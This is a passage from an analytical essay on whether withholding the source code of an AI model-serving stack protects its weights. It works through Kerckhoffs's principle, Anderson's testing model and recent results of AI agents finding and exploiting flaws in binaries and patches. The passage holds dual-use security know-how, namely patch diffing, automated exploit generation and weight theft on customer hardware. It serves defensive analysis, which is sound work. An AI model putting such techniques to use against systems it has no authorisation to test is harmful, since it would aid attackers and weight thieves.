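The fourth premise in the argument for secrecy is that withholding the source code hinders the attacker more than the defender. Cryptographers were already arguing about the value of secrecy in the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, which Gantmann and Akhawe give in English in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key. Even if no clerk is corrupt, when many people carry the same system, the enemy can capture it in any battle where one of them fights. A vendor's binary has the same problem once it is on many customers'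 servers.

*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern version of the principle, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. More generally, a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

A key is easy to replace. If the key to the trillion-parameter model leaks, the developer can immediately generate a new 32-byte key and re-encrypt the terabyte of weights in about 8 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. Replacing a program's design may take months, and an attacker who understood the old version will probably recognise most of the new one. But a new key protects only later shipments, because a thief who has the old key and the files encrypted with it can still decrypt them.

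Some officers in Kerckhoffs's time thought a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy three or four hours to break, because most orders were out of date by then. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. Likewise, an attacker who spends months studying a closed binary can use what they learn against every server that runs it.

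None of this requires a vendor to publish anything. Petitcolas notes that designers only have to treat the method as public while they create it. A vendor can design its serving stack to keep the weights safe even if everyone had the source code, and then withhold the source as an extra layer. Whether that layer is worth having depends on how much outside testing the vendor gives up.

### Anderson's model

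Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under a standard model of how testers find flaws. In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he lists the assumptions: there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent and identically distributed, testers discover them at random, and the vendor fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it.

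Suppose that a random test has a probability $\varepsilon_i$ of triggering flaw number $i$. The flaw then survives $t$ tests with a probability of about $e^{-\varepsilon_i t}$, so the chance that the next test triggers some remaining flaw is roughly

$$E(t) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, e^{-\varepsilon_i t}$$

(The sum in the main text of Anderson's paper omits the factor $\varepsilon_i$, but the appendix includes it.) Testers find the common flaws first, so $E$ falls over time. This means that $t$ tests remove at least $t \times E(t)$ flaws on average. They can't remove more than the $N_0$ flaws the program started with, so $E(t)$ is at most $N_0/t$. Anderson derives a bound of this kind by analogy with thermodynamics, then argues that over a wide range of $t$

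$$E(t) \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on the initial quality of the code. Twice as much testing halves the chance that an attacker's next attempt succeeds.

Now suppose that closing the source makes every flaw $\lambda$ times harder to find. If the defenders had already done their $t$ tests with the source, only the attackers are slower, and their chance per attempt falls to $K/\lambda t$. But if the defenders also had to work without the source, their $t$ tests were worth only $t/\lambda$, and they left more flaws behind. The attacker's chance is then

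$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

which is the same as if everyone had the source. With $\lambda = 5$, a flaw that took 10 minutes to find now takes 50, for both sides. Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

Vendors can test with the source code, but Anderson argues that a large commercial product has dozens of testers inside the company and perhaps tens of thousands outside it. Even at $\lambda = 100$, 50 insiders are equivalent to only 5,000 outsiders, so the outsiders soon do most of the testing. This argument probably fails for an AI serving stack that a few organisations run in closed data centres. The vendor's own staff may do most of the testing there, in which case $K/\lambda t$ is the better description and secrecy helps.

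Testing also has limits that have little to do with whether the source is open. Anderson gives the extreme case of a program with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has spent a million hours testing has a 0.1% chance of having already found that flaw.

### When secrecy wins

The model gives a test of the fourth premise. Let $L$ be the factor by which closed source slows attackers down, and let $M$ be the factor by which publishing the source would multiply useful defensive testing. Testing is useful only if someone finds a flaw, the vendor fixes it and customers install the fix. An attacker's chance of success per attempt is $K/Lt$ if the source is closed and $K/Mt$ if it is open, so closing the source lowers that chance only when $L$ exceeds $M$.

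To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after the vendor's own testing, an attacker with the source would need 1,000 hours on average to find a usable flaw. Suppose also that opening the source would triple useful testing, so $M = 3$.

| Source code | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Closed, $L = 10$ | 10,000 hours |
| Open, $M = 3$ | 3,000 hours |
| Closed, $L = 1.5$ | 1,500 hours |

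The attacker's search takes more than three times as long under secrecy as under openness when $L = 10$, but only half as long when $L = 1.5$.

$L$ may be very large for an outsider who can only send requests and has never seen the binary, but much smaller for a customer who has a copy. $M$ takes time to build up. On the day a vendor publishes its code, attackers get the full benefit, but outside researchers haven't fixed anything yet. The comparison applies only to the vendor's own code, because everyone can already read the source of FFmpeg and PyTorch.

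### How much secrecy slows attackers

In April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code after five years of keeping it open. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet attributes the decision to AI-driven security threats. According to Clubic's *L'IA tue-t-elle vraiment l'open source ?*, the company relied on a claim by the head of Hex Security that open applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than proprietary ones. One executive's round figure is weak evidence, but if it were right, secrecy would be the safer choice at $M = 3$.

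Research on AI agents suggests that $L$ is falling, at least for an attacker with the binary. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested agents on 20 components of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Their own agent, SLYP, found all 64 vulnerable entry functions in those components. In their default versions, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49, while the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35.

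Proving the flaws was harder. SLYP produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases. The default agents produced none, but became competitive once Lee and colleagues gave them the same specialised tools. SLYP has also found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, which earned $203,000 in rewards.

*Veritas* (2026), which studies stripped binaries, likewise finds that language models are more reliable when conventional analysis first recovers how data flow through the program and a test run then confirms each suspected flaw. An attacker who has only the binary therefore still has to do extra work, but much of that work is building tools they can reuse. Mythos Preview's results on closed-source programs also point to a smaller $L$. None of these results measures $L$ directly, which would require searching the same program with and without its source code and comparing the cost.

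### How much outside reviewers add

Flaws in public code can go unfound for years. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed the FFmpeg flaw since 2010. For much of the code in a serving stack, $M$ may therefore have been close to 1 until recently.

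AI tools have increased the number of outside reports, but somebody still has to check them and write the fixes. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's public count of 1,596 flaws reported across 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 (6%) of them. Many of the reports were probably recent, and a commercial vendor with paid staff should patch a larger share than volunteers do.

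Checking AI bug reports before sending them to maintainers can make the reports more useful. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

A vendor can also run the same AI tools on its own source without publishing it. Mythos Preview's thousand runs searching OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, which is very little for a company that sells a frontier model. AI may therefore lower $M$ as well as $L$, because it can cheaply replace some of the outside reviewers. If both factors are close to 1, how hard the vendor searches its own code and how quickly it fixes what it finds matter more.

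But outsiders do press vendors to fix flaws. Anderson recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. He also describes the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined them, so few flaws were reported. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

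### What a patch gives away

When a vendor fixes a flaw, the fix shows attackers where to look. An attacker can use a tool to match the functions in the old and new binaries and list the ones that changed. For example, the fix for the flaw Talos found in nvJPEG2000 would presumably add a comparison between a component's number and the number of components in the file. An attacker who sees that comparison can guess what the old version failed to check.

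This used to take skilled people weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite an analysis from 2020 in which 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, then gave Mythos Preview security patches for the open-source browser Firefox and for the closed-source core of Windows:

| | Firefox, open source | Windows, closed source |
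|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to all the crashes | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The two columns don't give a value for $L$, because the programs, the flaws and what an exploit had to achieve all differed. The model also received the names of many Windows functions, which Microsoft publishes, whereas a serving-stack vendor could withhold its own. Still, the missing source code didn't prevent the attacks. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

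Closed source's one advantage here is that a vendor can keep a fix private until the corrected binary is ready. If the vendor also encrypts the program image, customers can't compare the old and corrected versions. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they release the corrected program, with a median gap of 19 days in the Firefox sample. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into exploits before users have a fix.

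### Customers who don't update

An attacker normally depends on the victim being slow to install a patch, but on customer-held hardware the attacker may decide when to install it. A dishonest administrator can keep the old server running, compare its binary with the corrected one to find the flaw, and take as long as needed to attack the old server.

The developer can't assume that every customer who delays an update is dishonest. Anderson notes that customers may have good reason to wait, because an update might stop a critical system from working. A bank, for example, will normally want to test a new version first.

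Key release gives the developer some control, because a version the developer no longer approves can't get the decryption key the next time it starts. But a server that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory and can keep answering requests for months.

To force an update, the developer can build an expiry rule into the server program. For instance, the program might erase the weights and stop unless it receives fresh approval every 24 hours. The administrator can't remove the rule without changing the measurement. However, the program needs a clock that the host can't turn back, and an attacker who has already taken over the program can switch the rule off.

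Even 24 hours may be too long, since Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under one hour. The developer could withdraw approval for the old version before sending out the new one, but then the bank has an outage and must accept software it hasn't tested. A site with no outside connection is harder to protect, because its local key service won't receive the withdrawal until the customer brings in the new policy.

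Rules about decryption keys can't recall stolen weights, because an unencrypted copy on an offline machine works without a key. That makes it very important for the developer to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it.

### Letting some people look

A vendor can get outside testing without publishing its source code. The simplest way is a contract that lets a customer's experts read the code, perhaps on the vendor's own computers, if they promise not to disclose it. This adds useful testing, though probably less than publishing the code would. The customer's experts also work alongside the people the developer fears might steal the weights, so an independent auditor may suit both sides better.

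NVIDIA also mentions a review of the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Customers can compare the list with public databases of known flaws. Supplying the list reveals little extra, because an analyst can often identify the libraries from the binary.

An audit is more useful with a reproducible build. The auditor reads the source, compiles it and publishes the measurement of the result. The bank can then check that its server's attestation report contains that measurement, without seeing the source. But each audit covers only one version. If the auditor takes three weeks to approve every security fix, attackers have that long to exploit the flaw. An auditor who already knows the code can at least limit the urgent review to what has changed.

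Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to make the software images of every production build publicly available. Apple lists the images in a public log, where it can add entries but can't alter old ones undetected. Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove, through attestation, that they run software listed in the log.

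According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the binaries, start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, run demonstration models on it, and modify and debug the software. Apple has published source code, under a limited-use licence, only for certain components, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the program that filters logs to prevent accidental disclosure of data. Some auditors and researchers had access before the public did.

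Apple pays up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation doesn't cover. These rewards may attract better testers than an ordinary audit does. Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who attack a product after its release.

Apple's system, however, protects users' data on machines that Apple runs, whereas a developer that ships a model to a bank wants to protect its weights on machines that the bank runs. The most dangerous attacker is a customer who can already read the binary, so publishing it would add less risk than it might seem. The developer could let researchers test the server with an openly available model and keep its own weights out of the package. A reward won't persuade a thief who values the weights at far more than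 $1,000,000, but it may lead an honest researcher to report a flaw before the thief finds it.
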